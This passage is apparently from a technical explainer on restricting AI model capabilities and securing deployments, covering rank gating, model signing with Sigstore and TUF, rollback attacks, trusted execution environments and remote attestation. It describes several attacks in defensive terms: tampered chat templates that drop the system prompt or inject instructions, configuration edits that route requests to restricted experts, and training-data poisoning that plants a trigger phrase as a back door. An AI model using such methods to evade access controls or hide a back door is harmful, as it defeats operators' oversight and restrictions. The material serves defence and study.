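| Chemistry profile | 3.9 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 1.10 |
| Meet | 6.8 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 1.18 |
| Join | 3.0 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 1.02 |

These restrictions do not yet work well enough to serve as access control. Under the biology restriction, the model still answers about 61% of the biology questions correctly, and its accuracy falls more in chemistry than in biology. The cybersecurity profile had no restricting effect on the new questions. The chemistry profile appeared to remove 16 points on the questions used in the search, three times its actual effect.

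The meet restricts both subjects more than either profile does. It can perform only computations that both profiles allow, so if losing computations never helps a model, the meet can't do better than either profile on any subject. That assumption isn't strictly true, since a lower rank raised accuracy in 383 of 2,016 tests on single matrices. The join in the table also did worse on unrelated subjects than either profile, perhaps by chance. But across 180 comparisons on new questions, no meet weakened a profile's restriction by more than 2.4 points. Vanagas and colleagues therefore conclude that security approximately composes.

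The losses of usefulness from separate restriction profiles don't simply add up, because an answer is either right or wrong. Suppose the model prefers the right answer by a margin of 1.0, and each of two profiles reduces the margin by 0.6. Either profile alone leaves a margin of 0.4, so the answer is still right, but both together leave −0.2, so the answer is wrong. Two profiles that each do no measurable harm could in principle make every answer wrong when combined. In the model SmolLM2-1.7B, no single profile changed accuracy on unrelated subjects by more than 1.6 points, but all three together reduced it by 17.1. Because tests of individual restrictions don't predict their combined effect, an operator has to test every combination that a user might have.

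Rank gating also assumes that users can only send queries. The server holds the full model, so a thief who copies the checkpoint can set every rank to the maximum. Someone who can edit Ben's profile on the server can raise his ranks to the maximum by changing a few numbers.

### Comparison of the methods

All the hosted methods in the table also need trusted identity and policy services. With keyed weights on users' own machines, the person who hands out the keys takes over that role.

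| Method | What else has to be trusted | What a stolen checkpoint reveals | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Gateway, installation process, data filtering | From Ben's server, a model that never trained on the restricted subject | Tests up to 5 billion weights, with better removal at larger sizes |
| One model with an output filter | The filter and the code that applies it | The full capability, with no filter | In commercial use, with limited public data on accuracy |
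| GRAM, all modules on one server | Module switches, cache separation, inference engine, training labels | Every module | Close to data filtering from 50 million to 5 billion weights, measured by text prediction |
| GRAM, restricted module left off | Gateway, installation process, training labels | The shared weights and any permitted modules | The same tests, including resistance to limited fine-tuning |
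| Rank gating | Profiles, the code that applies them, cache separation, inference engine | The full model | Losses of a few points in restricted subjects on 1.7-billion-weight models |
| Keyed weights | Key generation, every key holder and their machines | The public model, and restricted weights that are unusable unless the thief gets the key | Three attacks failed on a 180-million-weight model, with no proof of security |

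## How is a signed model manifest made and verified?

Every hosted method of restricting capabilities depends on the server loading the right files. A signed manifest lists a checkpoint's files and their hashes under one signature. Before loading the model, the server can use the manifest to detect a change, such as a restricted expert's weights copied over a public expert's.

The most developed format for such manifests is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, created it with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the signing tool in April 2025, and the specification followed in June.

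### Making the manifest

Suppose a developer is about to release a checkpoint of three files. The file config.json holds settings such as the number of layers and experts, tokenizer.json holds the tokenizer's vocabulary, and model.safetensors holds the weights. The signing tool takes four steps:

1. It hashes every file, with SHA-256 unless the developer chooses another function.
2. It lists each file's path beside its hash. The list follows in-toto, a standard format for claims about software.
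3. It puts the list in an envelope and signs it, so that one signature covers all three files.
4. It attaches the verification material, which is whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate.

Signing produces a small separate file, often named model.sig, that is distributed with the checkpoint. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that using a separate file lets the format work with any kind of model without repackaging it.

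Signing each file separately would be simpler, but an intruder could then combine the tokenizer from one release with the weights from another, and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) raises this problem and also explains that if the whole checkpoint is signed as one block, a one-line change to a setting means processing all the weights again. With a list of file hashes, the developer can reuse the hashes of unchanged files and sign only the new list.

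### Choosing a signing key

The tool supports several kinds of key, which differ mainly in what happens when an attacker gets hold of one.

| Method | What the verifier needs | What an attacker with access can do |
|---|---|---|
| Plain key pair | The developer's public key | Sign anything until every verifier stops trusting the key |
| Certificate | The certificate of the authority that vouches for the developer | Sign anything until the certificate expires or the authority revokes it |
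| Key in a hardware module | The matching public key or certificate | Request signatures while they can reach the module, but not copy the key |
| Sigstore | The signer's account name and login provider, and Sigstore's own public keys | Sign as that account until its owner regains control, leaving a public record |

Sigstore is a free service for signing software. Its method is often called keyless, although it uses a key for a few minutes. Suppose Carla signs releases for the developer. Her computer creates a key pair in memory, and she logs in with a provider such as Google, GitHub or her company's login service. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a short-lived certificate that ties the new public key to her account. Her computer signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. A transparency log is a public, append-only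 record, and people who monitor it can detect any change to past entries.

Carla's computer can now discard the private key so that no one can steal it later. Her certificate soon expires, but the log entry has a signed timestamp, which a verifier can use years later to confirm that she signed while the certificate was valid. A training pipeline can sign the same way with a workload identity, without a person logging in.

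In exchange, more services enter the TCB. Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes what an attacker gains by compromising each one. Someone who takes over Carla's account can sign whatever she could. Someone who takes over the login provider can sign as any of its users, and someone who takes over Fulcio can get a certificate in anyone's name. The logs let Carla discover signatures that she didn't make, but only if she or somebody else looks for them.

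A laboratory that does not want outsiders to learn when it signs an unreleased model can use a private instance of Sigstore, which the signing tool supports (Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, 2025). However, fewer people can then monitor the log, and an intruder in the laboratory's network might gain access to both the certificate authority and the log.

### Verifying it

A server that is about to load the checkpoint should do the following:

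1. Verify the signature on the list. This detects any change to the list since Carla signed it.
2. Confirm that the signature comes from the expected signer. A stranger can also produce a valid signature, so the operator has to name the signer in advance.
3. With Sigstore, confirm that the log contains an entry for this signature, made while the certificate was valid.
4. Hash every file on disk again.
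5. Compare the two lists, looking for changed, missing and extra files.
6. Refuse to load the model if there is any mismatch.

The signing tool has default settings for hashing and signing, but none for verification, because each operator must decide whom to trust. For its Granite models, IBM tells users to accept only signatures from one particular IBM account, authenticated through IBM's own login service. Users specify the login service because a careless provider elsewhere might let a stranger register the same address.

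The third step is easy to get wrong. Positive Technologies' *Unknown · Sigstore-Java · CVE-2024-53267* describes a flaw in a Java version of the Sigstore verifier. The verifier checked that a log entry was genuine but not that it concerned the file being verified, so an attacker could attach an unrelated entry to make an unlogged signature appear logged. Version 1.1.0 fixed the flaw. The verifier is part of the TCB, and NVIDIA recommends checking the signing tool's hash when installing it.

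Now suppose an intruder has reached the operator's storage, altered the weights and added a file. The hashes here are invented and shortened:

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash on disk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 4be1… | 4be1… | Match |
| tokenizer.json | 90c7… | 90c7… | Match |
| model.safetensors | a35f… | e812… | Altered |
| chat_template.jinja | None | 77d0… | Added |

The signature passes the first three steps because the intruder hasn't touched the manifest. The server finds the problem only when it compares the hashes, and it should then refuse the whole checkpoint. If the intruder also edits the manifest to say e812…, the signature check fails. If they sign the edited manifest with their own key, the signature is valid but comes from the wrong signer.

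Missing files matter too. Red Hat demonstrates this with a signed Granite model by deleting config.json, after which the tool reports a signature mismatch.

### Options that ignore files

The option `--ignore-unsigned-files` makes the tool check only the files in the manifest and accept any others. An operator might turn it on if a stray file keeps causing verification to fail. But if the intruder in the example had only added chat_template.jinja and not changed the weights, verification with this option would succeed.

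The added file could still change what the model does. Inference software often looks for optional files by name, and may load a chat template, an adapter or program code just because it is in the directory. NVIDIA signs folders of instructions and scripts in the same format. *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, which covers these folders, advises strict verification for production releases unless there is a documented reason to allow extra files.

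Ignoring a named path is less risky. By default, the tool skips files belonging to Git, a version-tracking program, and IBM's instructions do the same. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* describes ignored files as ones that don't affect the model's behaviour or that the developer won't distribute. The tool can't confirm this, so whoever lists the exceptions has to be right about which files the inference engine reads.

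Checking only some files can be reasonable. A model hub (a website that distributes models) may offer the same weights in three formats, and a user who downloads one shouldn't need the other two. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), counts partial verification among the benefits of listing files individually. An operator with restricted capabilities can get the same benefit without the risk by copying the files it needs into an empty directory, signing a new manifest for exactly those files and verifying it strictly.

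### How does a log prove that it contains an entry?

A server doesn't need to download the whole log to find Carla's signature. The signature file can include an inclusion proof, which works like the Merkle proof for one file in a checkpoint, but with log entries in place of files. Real logs use a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, but a toy function makes the steps easier to follow:

H(x, y) = (3x + 7y) mod 101

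Suppose the log has four entries, whose hashes are 12, 40, 30 and 8, and Carla's signature is the second. The log computes

a = H(12, 40) = 316 mod 101 = 13

b = H(30, 8) = 146 mod 101 = 45

root = H(13, 45) = 354 mod 101 = 51

and signs the root along with the time. The proof for Carla's entry consists of the numbers 12 and 45 and their positions in the tree. The server hashes her entry to get 40, combines it with 12 to get 13, combines that with 45 to get 51, and finds that the result matches the signed root.

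If an attacker presented the same proof with a forged entry whose hash was 41, the server would compute 20 and then 72, so it would reject the entry. A forger could easily find another entry that passes the check with the toy function, but has no practical way to find one with SHA-256.

An inclusion proof doesn't show that everyone sees the same log. A dishonest log operator could show Ben's server a version with a forged signature and Carla one without it. Monitors guard against this by comparing the signed roots that different people receive, and by checking that each new version still contains every earlier entry. Sigstore's *Security model* warns that misbehaviour by Rekor or Fulcio might go undetected if no third party monitors the logs.

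### How long does verification take?

Most of the verification time goes to hashing the weights, since the signature and log entry are small and quick to check. A server that hashes 2 GB per second needs 30 seconds for a 60 GB checkpoint, the size of Huang and Singh's 30-billion-weight base model. At the same speed, a Llama 3.1 model that NVIDIA lists at 131 GB takes about 66 seconds, and a one-terabyte model takes more than eight minutes.

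Each step of SHA-256 depends on the one before, so the hashing of a single file can't be split across processor cores. The signing tool can instead divide large files into shards, 1 GB each by default, and hash several at once. The 60 GB checkpoint becomes 60 shards. Eight workers that each hash 2 GB a second need eight rounds of half a second, or four seconds. This requires the disk to deliver 16 GB a second. If it delivers only 5, the hashing takes at least 12 seconds however many workers there are.

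Sharding makes the manifest longer, because it needs a hash for every shard. The verifier also has to divide the files the same way the signer did, but the tool can work out the right settings from the signature file. It also supports BLAKE3, a hash function that doesn't need shards because it can process different parts of one file in parallel.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that hashing on ordinary processors is too slow for production systems that sign and verify at every stage, and proposes using the GPU. *Sentry* (2025) also concentrates on hashing large models and datasets, and adopts Sigstore's signature format. The argument for faster hashing is stronger for systems that check many models. At 2 GB a second, hashing a 60 GB model takes 30 seconds, which a server that restarts once a week can easily spare. A hub checking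 10,000 such models would keep one machine busy for about three and a half days.

### What should the manifest cover?

Other files besides the weights affect a model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a developer signs only some files, such as the weights, and leaves out templates and metadata. Signing the entire release and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack, but the paper reports that open model hubs rarely do this, because people treat templates and configuration as freely editable text.

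The chat template, for example, arranges the system prompt and the user's message into one sequence, with markers that separate them. An intruder who edits a few lines of it could leave out the system prompt or add an instruction to every request. An intruder could also change which number the tokenizer assigns to each word. A filter that checks Ben's text may then process a harmless question while the model receives a different one.

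A tampered configuration can undermine access control. If an intruder raised the number of experts per token above 128, the number of public experts in Huang and Singh's modified layers, and the engine accepted the change, a denied request could be routed to private experts.

Adapters need signatures too, and each adapter's manifest should identify the base model it was made for. CoSAI suggests computing a root hash over the complete list of files, which lets other documents refer to the model by a single value.

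The original model's signature does not cover a quantized copy, because quantization changes the weight files. Storing 30 billion weights in four bits each, for example, reduces the checkpoint from 60 GB to about 15 GB, and the new hash bears no relation to the old one. CoSAI recommends that whoever fine-tunes, distills or quantizes a model sign the result. An operator who downloads a quantized copy is therefore trusting both the original developer and the person who converted it. If the new manifest includes the original's root hash and the conversion is exactly repeatable, the operator can repeat the conversion and compare the results.

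The policy that names the restricted modules also needs a signature. If an intruder deletes a private expert from the list, the routing code will treat that expert as public, even though every weight is still correct. Policies change more often than weights, so the operator may prefer to sign the two separately. Each policy should then include the root hash of its checkpoint, because expert 130 could be restricted in one model and harmless in another.

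### Old versions and stolen keys

Suppose version 3 of a checkpoint has a serious fault because someone mislabelled part of the training text and the public weights learned virology from it. The developer signs a corrected version 4, but an intruder replaces it on the operator's disk with version 3 and its original signature file. Verification succeeds because version 3 is a genuine release from the right signer. This is a rollback attack, and an ordinary OMS signature contains nothing that would alert the server to a newer version.

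In a similar attack, an intruder substitutes a different model. If the developer signs Ana's and Ben's checkpoints with the same key, the intruder can put Ana's on Ben's server and the signature check will still pass. To prevent this, the deployment configuration should specify the exact root hash that each server may load, not only the signer.

The Update Framework (TUF) is a set of rules for distributing software safely, with remedies for rollback and stolen keys. A TUF repository publishes signed metadata about the current files, with a version number and an expiry date. A server stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects anything lower, so it would reject the old metadata for version 3. An intruder might instead block all updates to keep the server from receiving version 4, but the expiry date limits how long this can work. If the metadata expires after one day, the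 server will detect within a day that it isn't receiving updates.

As with short-lived tokens, short expiry dates make outages worse, so the operator must decide in advance whether a server with expired metadata stops completely or refuses only restricted requests. Operators sometimes need to return to an old version when a new one is faulty. Under TUF, the developer signs new metadata with a higher version number that points to the old files, so the server can distinguish an authorized return from an attack.

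TUF protects against stolen keys by using different keys for different tasks. A small set of root keys determines which other keys are valid, and their holders keep them offline. Sigstore distributes its own public keys this way. It has five root key holders from different companies and universities, and its documentation gives the example of requiring three of five signatures to add an important new key. With that threshold, a thief would need three root keys, and the holders could still replace keys after losing two.

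When someone steals an ordinary signing key, the root key holders can revoke it and publish a replacement. Sigstore notes that the revocation can include the time of the theft, so servers still accept signatures made before then. This requires a reliable record of when each signature was made. With a plain key pair, a thief can put any date on a forged signature, so the developer may have to sign every genuine release again. A log entry records the time independently of the key, although someone who controlled the log could falsify the time.

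Carla signs with a temporary Sigstore key, so if an attacker takes over her account, there is no long-term key to revoke. She has to regain the account, search the log for signatures she didn't make and tell operators to block those files. A small organisation can block them with a simple blocklist, but the list has to reach every server, and an intruder who can stop updates can also stop the list.

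Revocation also has no immediate effect on a model already in memory. A server that verifies its checkpoint only at start-up could keep running a withdrawn version for weeks, so servers need to check for revocations while they run and unload any model that has been revoked.

### Who signs models?

Adoption began with a few large companies. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. IBM publishes signatures for Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. The signing tool's own listing still described it as alpha in October 2025, six months after the first stable release.

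Signing is more common than automatic verification. NIM, NVIDIA's packaged inference software, automatically compares downloaded files with stored checksums but leaves the customer to verify the signature. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains how to do this on a separately downloaded copy of the model, so the check doesn't directly cover the copy that NIM downloads for itself. The customer also downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate from NVIDIA's services, so an attacker who controlled all three downloads could replace them with a matching set. The customer can reduce this risk by obtaining the certificate once, confirming it through another channel and keeping it for later checks.

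Model hubs would be a natural place to check signatures automatically. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says the tool's designers intended hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle to verify signatures when a developer uploads a model, and training software to sign models as it saves them. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that validates models in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers. Automatic checks make verification easier, but operators still need to verify a model themselves even if a hub has checked it. CoSAI advises users to verify a model immediately after downloading it and again just before loading it, because someone could alter the files in between.

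CoSAI also recommends signing as early as possible. An insider could change the weights between training and release, and a signature made at publication would cover the changed weights. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signatures don't protect against this. CoSAI suggests signing both early and at publication.

The guidance describes three levels of maturity. At the first, an organisation signs each model as a set of files. At the second, it links each model's signature to those of the models it came from. At the third, it adds signed details about training and testing, and software uses them to decide automatically which models may run. A service like Huang and Singh's needs at least some of the second level's linking, because its private experts sit inside a public model that another company trained. The operator should be able to trace the public weights to that company and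 the private ones to whoever added them.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Google (2025) describes the purpose of model signing as letting users verify that the model an application uses is exactly the one its developers created. A signature alone shows only that someone with access to a particular key or account signed the files. It does not show that the files were sound when they were signed or that the server later ran them.

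In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' software while the company was building it. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers as a normal update. The intruders didn't need to steal a signing key, although CoSAI cites the attack as a case of leaked keys.

The same could happen to a model. An attacker might poison the training data so that the public experts answer restricted questions whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. The developer, unaware of this back door, would sign the weights, and they would pass verification on every server. A mistake, such as mislabelled training text, has the same effect.

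Finding these problems requires tests and reviews before signing. NVIDIA's instructions for agent skills are to scan the directory, deal with the findings, and then sign exactly the files that will be published.

Developers can also sign test results. CoSAI distinguishes claims about a model's hash, claims about how it was produced, and claims about its properties, such as a benchmark score. For instance, an outside laboratory could sign a statement that the model with a given root hash answered 3 of 500 restricted questions with its private experts switched off. Nobody could change the 3 to a 0 or attach the result to a different model without invalidating the signature. The signature wouldn't show whether the 500 questions were difficult enough.

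CoSAI expects users to stop trusting anyone who makes false claims. This works reasonably well when an operator can choose among many developers, but less well when the company that trained the model also runs the service and signs its own test results, because Ana and Ben can reject its signature only if they stop using the service.

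## How can anyone confirm which software and weights are running?

A signed manifest does not stop an intruder from replacing the weights after the server has checked them but before it loads them, which puts an unsigned model into memory. Nor does it stop an intruder with deeper access from replacing the verification program with one that approves everything.

### Closing the gap between checking and loading

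Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, measured what happens when someone swaps a file after its hash has been checked. They built a service that runs a small public model with a private LoRA adapter, and compared two ways of loading the public model. Both first read the files and checked their hashes. The inference library then opened the files again when loading by name, but received the same bytes the service had just checked when loading from memory.

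After the swap, all 180 outputs changed when the service loaded the file by name, and none changed when it loaded it from memory. None of the 24 attempts to swap the file before the check succeeded, whichever loading method the service used.

Loading weights from memory requires an engine that supports it. An operator can also prevent changes to the files. When Li and colleagues put everything on a read-only disk image, all 24 attempts by the service's account to write to it failed, and both loading methods produced the same outputs.

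The operating system enforces the read-only setting, so somebody who controls the storage hardware may still be able to change the disk from outside. A Linux feature called dm-verity detects such changes by checking the disk block by block. Whoever builds the disk computes a Merkle tree over its blocks, which are usually 4 kilobytes each, so a 60 GB checkpoint has about 15 million. Each time the engine reads a block, the kernel hashes it and follows the tree through about four levels to the root. If the result doesn't match the expected root hash, the engine gets a read error instead of altered weights. Tinfoil, a company that sells private inference, stores its models this way.

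The kernel does this checking, so an intruder who replaces the kernel or the expected root hash can still load any weights. Another program could check the kernel, but something would then have to check that program. The chain of checks has to begin with a component that the intruder can't change, and in current systems this is the processor.

### Trusted execution environments

A processor can protect software from the machine's own administrator by running it in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Early versions, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single program. According to Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), they were impractical for large models because they had little memory and needed specially written software.

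Newer processors can protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host never receives. A host administrator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext, but can still switch the machine off.

However, a TEE protects whatever software is inside it, even if an intruder put it there, so Ana and the operator also need evidence of which software is running.

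### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation provides that evidence in the form of a hardware-signed report that somebody far away can check. The IETF's RFC 9334, published in 2023, gives the participants standard names:

| Role | Task | Who might do it in Ana's service |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produce evidence about its own software | The model server |
| Endorser | Vouch for the attester's hardware | Intel, AMD or NVIDIA |
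| Reference value provider | Supply the measurements of approved software | The team that builds the server's software |
| Verifier | Check the evidence against those values | An attestation service |
| Relying party | Act on the verifier's result | The service that holds the key to the weights, or Ana's own software |

The process begins when the server starts. In a measured boot, each stage is hashed before it runs, and the hash goes into a protected register. The register combines every new hash with its previous value:

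R_new = H(R_old, hash of the next component)

The toy function from the transparency log example, H(x, y) = (3x + 7y) mod 101, can also show how the register changes. Suppose the register starts at 0 and the firmware, kernel and configuration have the hashes 12, 40 and 30. The register goes to 84, then 27, then 89. If an intruder alters the kernel so that its hash is 41, the register goes to 84, then 34, then 9. The altered kernel can add more values but can't set the register directly, and with a real hash function it has no practical way to reach 89.

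The remaining steps release the key that decrypts the weights:

1. The server creates a key pair inside the TEE.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurements, the nonce and a fingerprint of the server's public key.
4. The verifier confirms that the signature leads back to the chip maker, that the nonce is the one it sent, that the firmware is recent enough and that debugging is off.
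5. It compares the measurements with the reference values.
6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weight-decryption key with the server's public key. Only that server can read it.
7. The server decrypts the weights inside the TEE and loads them.

The nonce prevents an intruder from replaying a report that the server produced before the intruder changed its software. The fingerprint prevents an intruder from forwarding a genuine report from an honest server and collecting the key on another machine. Li and colleagues altered the nonce, the public key and similar details in 18 tests, and their verifier rejected every one. They also started a modified program that still reported its old, approved name. The measurements didn't match, so the adapter's owner withheld the key and the client withheld its questions.

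Even when a report is genuine, the verifier must decide whether to accept it. The cloud machine in that study had out-of-date firmware, so a strict policy rejected it every time. Li and colleagues had to explicitly accept the old firmware to run their experiments. An operator in the same position would need to know which security flaws the missing updates fix.

The verifier can be a separate service or software on the customer's side. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, describes using both in *Remote Attestation*. On AMD hardware, software on the customer's side checks the evidence, which RFC 9334 calls the background-check model. On Intel hardware, Intel's attestation service checks the evidence and issues a token that the server shows to customers, like a passport. The token is easier to check but adds Intel's service to the TCB.

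Getting a new report from the processor for every request would be too slow for a busy service, so Cohere relies on passports that expire within minutes. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) uses a signed timestamp instead of a nonce, so one report can serve many clients for a few minutes.

Repeating the attestation can reveal that a server is running a version the operator has withdrawn. It usually can't reveal a break-in after start-up, because if an attacker exploits a bug in the running engine, the next report will contain the same boot measurements.

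### Which settings does the measurement cover?

A server loads its weights after it has started, so a boot measurement doesn't include them automatically. Tinfoil puts the root hash of each model's disk in a configuration file and the hash of that file in the kernel's start-up command, which the processor measures. Changing one weight would change the root hash, the configuration file and the measurement.

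The measured configuration should also include the settings that control access. For a service like Huang and Singh's, these include the list of restricted experts and the policy service's public key. If that key were in an ordinary settings file, an intruder could start the approved software and connect it to a false policy service that grants Ben access to everything, and the attestation report would still look correct.

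Tinfoil protects a comparable setting, the table that links each model to its approved source, by compiling it into the router, the program that sends requests to its model servers. Changing the table therefore changes the router's measurement. Tinfoil's other systems can give the router a list of machines, but the router rejects any machine that doesn't match the table.

The measurement can also omit software that arrives after start-up. Kubernetes, for example, often downloads a program only once the virtual machine is running. Asad and colleagues describe C8s, a design for Kubernetes developed by the company they work for. It closes this gap by measuring a rule instead of the program. The measured configuration contains either a list of permitted programs or a public key for checking signatures, and the machine refuses any program that is neither listed nor validly signed.

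### Combining the CPU's report with the GPU's

Large models run mostly on GPUs, which have their own memory. If only the CPU is protected, an administrator might be able to read the weights in the GPU's memory or on the connection between the two chips. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that isolates their memory from the host, encrypts traffic to and from the CPU, and signs a report with a key that NVIDIA builds into the chip.

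A verifier then has two reports to check, and it also has to know that they come from the same system. Otherwise, an intruder could combine a genuine report from one machine's CPU with a genuine report from a GPU somewhere else. Current designs link them in two ways:

- The verifier checks both. NVIDIA has an attestation service that compares the CPU's and GPU's evidence with known-good values before anyone releases a key. C8s similarly includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report.
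- The CPU's software checks the GPU. Tinfoil's virtual machine examines the GPU's report as it starts and shuts down if the check fails. The code for this check is part of the CPU's measurement, so a client who verifies the CPU has indirectly verified the GPU as well.

The second method makes verification simpler for the client, but the client has to trust that the checking code is correct.

A GPU without a confidential mode can be attached to a protected virtual machine, but data then travels between the chips unencrypted. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, warns that this is not fully secure, and it leaves connections between GPUs outside its scope. NVIDIA has since added encrypted links for up to eight GPUs on its newer systems. If a model needs several machines, each one must pass attestation and refuse data from any that fail.

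### From a measurement to source code

If Ana receives a valid report with the measurement 89, she knows that the server started the software with that measurement. She can't tell from the number whether this software masks the restricted experts or records her questions. To learn that, somebody has to read the source code and show that it produces the measured program.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three ways to establish the connection:

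- **Reproducible builds.** Each party repeats the build and compares hashes, as an operator can do with two build machines. Every stage has to be exactly repeatable, including the final packaging.
- **Binary analysis.** Specialists compare the finished program with the source using analysis tools. This helps when an exact rebuild isn't possible.
- **A third party's program.** Everyone uses software that an outside organisation has built and checked, which is only as good as that organisation's checks.

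C8s adds another option, which is to run the compiler inside a TEE and have the hardware sign a report linking the source code to the finished program. This doesn't require an exact rebuild, but anyone who relies on the report must also trust the build machine's TEE.

A reproducible build of a program with a back door will contain the back door every time, so someone still has to inspect the code. There can be an enormous amount of it, since an inference server may include an operating system, GPU drivers, Python, PyTorch and an engine such as vLLM. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only what the server needs.

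The developer may also want to keep its inference code secret, in which case it could show the code only to the cloud provider or to an auditor. Ana would then depend on their judgement, but she could at least confirm that the version they examined is the one running.

A transparency log can prevent a developer from secretly giving one customer different software from everyone else. Tinfoil publishes its expected measurements in Sigstore's log, and its client software sends a question only if the server's report matches them. If Tinfoil prepared a special version for Ana's server, it would have to publish that version's measurements in the log, or her software would reject it.

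### Who controls the key to the weights?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the service that releases the key.

A key service from the cloud provider is the easiest to set up, because it may already be able to check attestation reports. But an attacker who takes over the model owner's cloud account can edit the release policy to add themselves, and the cloud provider may be able to bypass it.

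The model owner can instead run a key service on its own machine. This removes the cloud provider from the decision, but the owner has to build the service securely, verify reports correctly and protect the connection to the cloud.

The third choice is to run the key service inside a TEE, so that the key never leaves it. This matches the strictest recommendations in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report that defines five levels of security. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to withstand attackers ranging from leading hacking groups to the most capable states. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, models at these levels need a key created and stored in a TEE, audited and signed code, and a TEE that resists physical attack. But some TEEs have no permanent storage, so a key service inside one may have to run continuously to keep its keys.

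C8s uses two services to verify a server and give it the key. A service in the cloud verifies the server and forwards the server's report to another service that the model's owner runs. The owner's service verifies the report again and encrypts the key for that server, so the cloud service never sees the key. If an owner can't run such a service, the cloud service can fetch the key and pass it on, but an attacker who controls the cloud service at that moment could copy the key.

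Whoever manages the release policy also has to remove old versions from it. Otherwise, an attacker who finds a flaw in last year's server software could start that version, obtain the weights with a genuine report and then exploit the flaw. This resembles the rollback attack on signed models and has a similar remedy. The key service should reject measurements that the operator has withdrawn.

Separate keys could also help to enforce access. An operator could encrypt the restricted modules with a different key from the base model and release that key only to servers that Ana's group uses. Someone who copied every file from Ben's server would then be unable to read the restricted weights. Li and colleagues' service similarly combines a public base model with an encrypted adapter that has its own owner. NVIDIA proposes encrypted delivery for whole models that run in a customer's own data centre,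 so that the customer can use the weights without being able to read them.

### What can outsiders check in systems already in use?

Most deployed systems of this kind aim to keep users' questions private from the operator. Gloria Z describes a pattern common to the designs of Apple, Google, Meta's WhatsApp and Tinfoil, in which the user's software verifies the TEE and then opens an encrypted connection that ends inside it. The same mechanisms could show that a server includes a mask, although none of these services advertises that. The services differ in how much they let outsiders inspect.

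| Service | Main hardware | What outsiders can examine | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own chips | Software images in a public log, and source code for some components | Apple as chip designer, developer and operator |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google's TPU processors | The published design and an outside security firm's assessment | Google as chip designer, developer and operator |
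| Meta's Private Processing | AMD and NVIDIA | Hashes of approved software in a log that another company keeps | The chip makers, and Meta's code where outsiders can't read it |
| Tinfoil | AMD or Intel, with NVIDIA | Source code, a reproducible system image and logged measurements | The chip makers, and whoever inspected the code |
| Cohere's encrypted Model Vault | AMD or Intel, with NVIDIA | Attestation reports, and later the serving code if Cohere publishes it as planned | The chip makers, Cohere's code and, on Intel systems, Intel's attestation service |

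Apple goes further than most by letting researchers run its server software on their own computers. But Apple also signs the hardware reports that outsiders would use to check its servers. An operator that uses AMD and NVIDIA chips avoids this conflict, since it would need those companies' cooperation, or a flaw in their products, to forge a report.

Cohere's service is the newest. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported its launch on 16 September. Software on the customer's machine verifies the server before sending anything, and the server starts from a read-only, measured disk. A Cohere director told Kerner that nobody, including Cohere and the cloud provider, can access customer data. The guarantee in Cohere's security documentation is narrower and doesn't cover attacks that need deep physical access, or information such as the timing and size of requests.

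The same director said that every inference returns an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens on every request or once at start-up. Cohere's documentation suggests something in between on Intel hardware, where a passport lasts a few minutes. The larger limitation for now is that the code is unpublished, so a customer can confirm that the server runs the software Cohere registered with Intel but can't read the code to see what it does.

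Operators who build their own service also have to decide how much to put in each TEE. In C8s, several programs can share one protected virtual machine, or each can have its own. If Ana's and Ben's model servers share a virtual machine, a flaw in its kernel could let Ben's server read the restricted weights. Giving each server its own virtual machine prevents this, but then the servers can't share a GPU unless the hardware can partition it. C8s therefore recommends sharing a virtual machine only where one organisation owns all the work and wants to use its GPUs efficiently.

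### How much does it cost to run?

The largest measurement comes from NVIDIA, which sells the hardware. It ran Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, on its B300 GPUs with confidential mode on and off. Confidential mode reduced tokens per second by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the workload. The average loss was about 4.9% for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 2.8% for prompts of 8,192. At a loss of 5%, an operator that needed 100 GPUs without confidential mode would need about 105 with it.

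Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data and starting each piece of work on the GPU, so many small pieces add more delay than a few large ones. NVIDIA used inference software modified to reduce these delays, and an operator with older software might see a larger slowdown. Attestation usually happens once at start-up and then adds no delay to each request.

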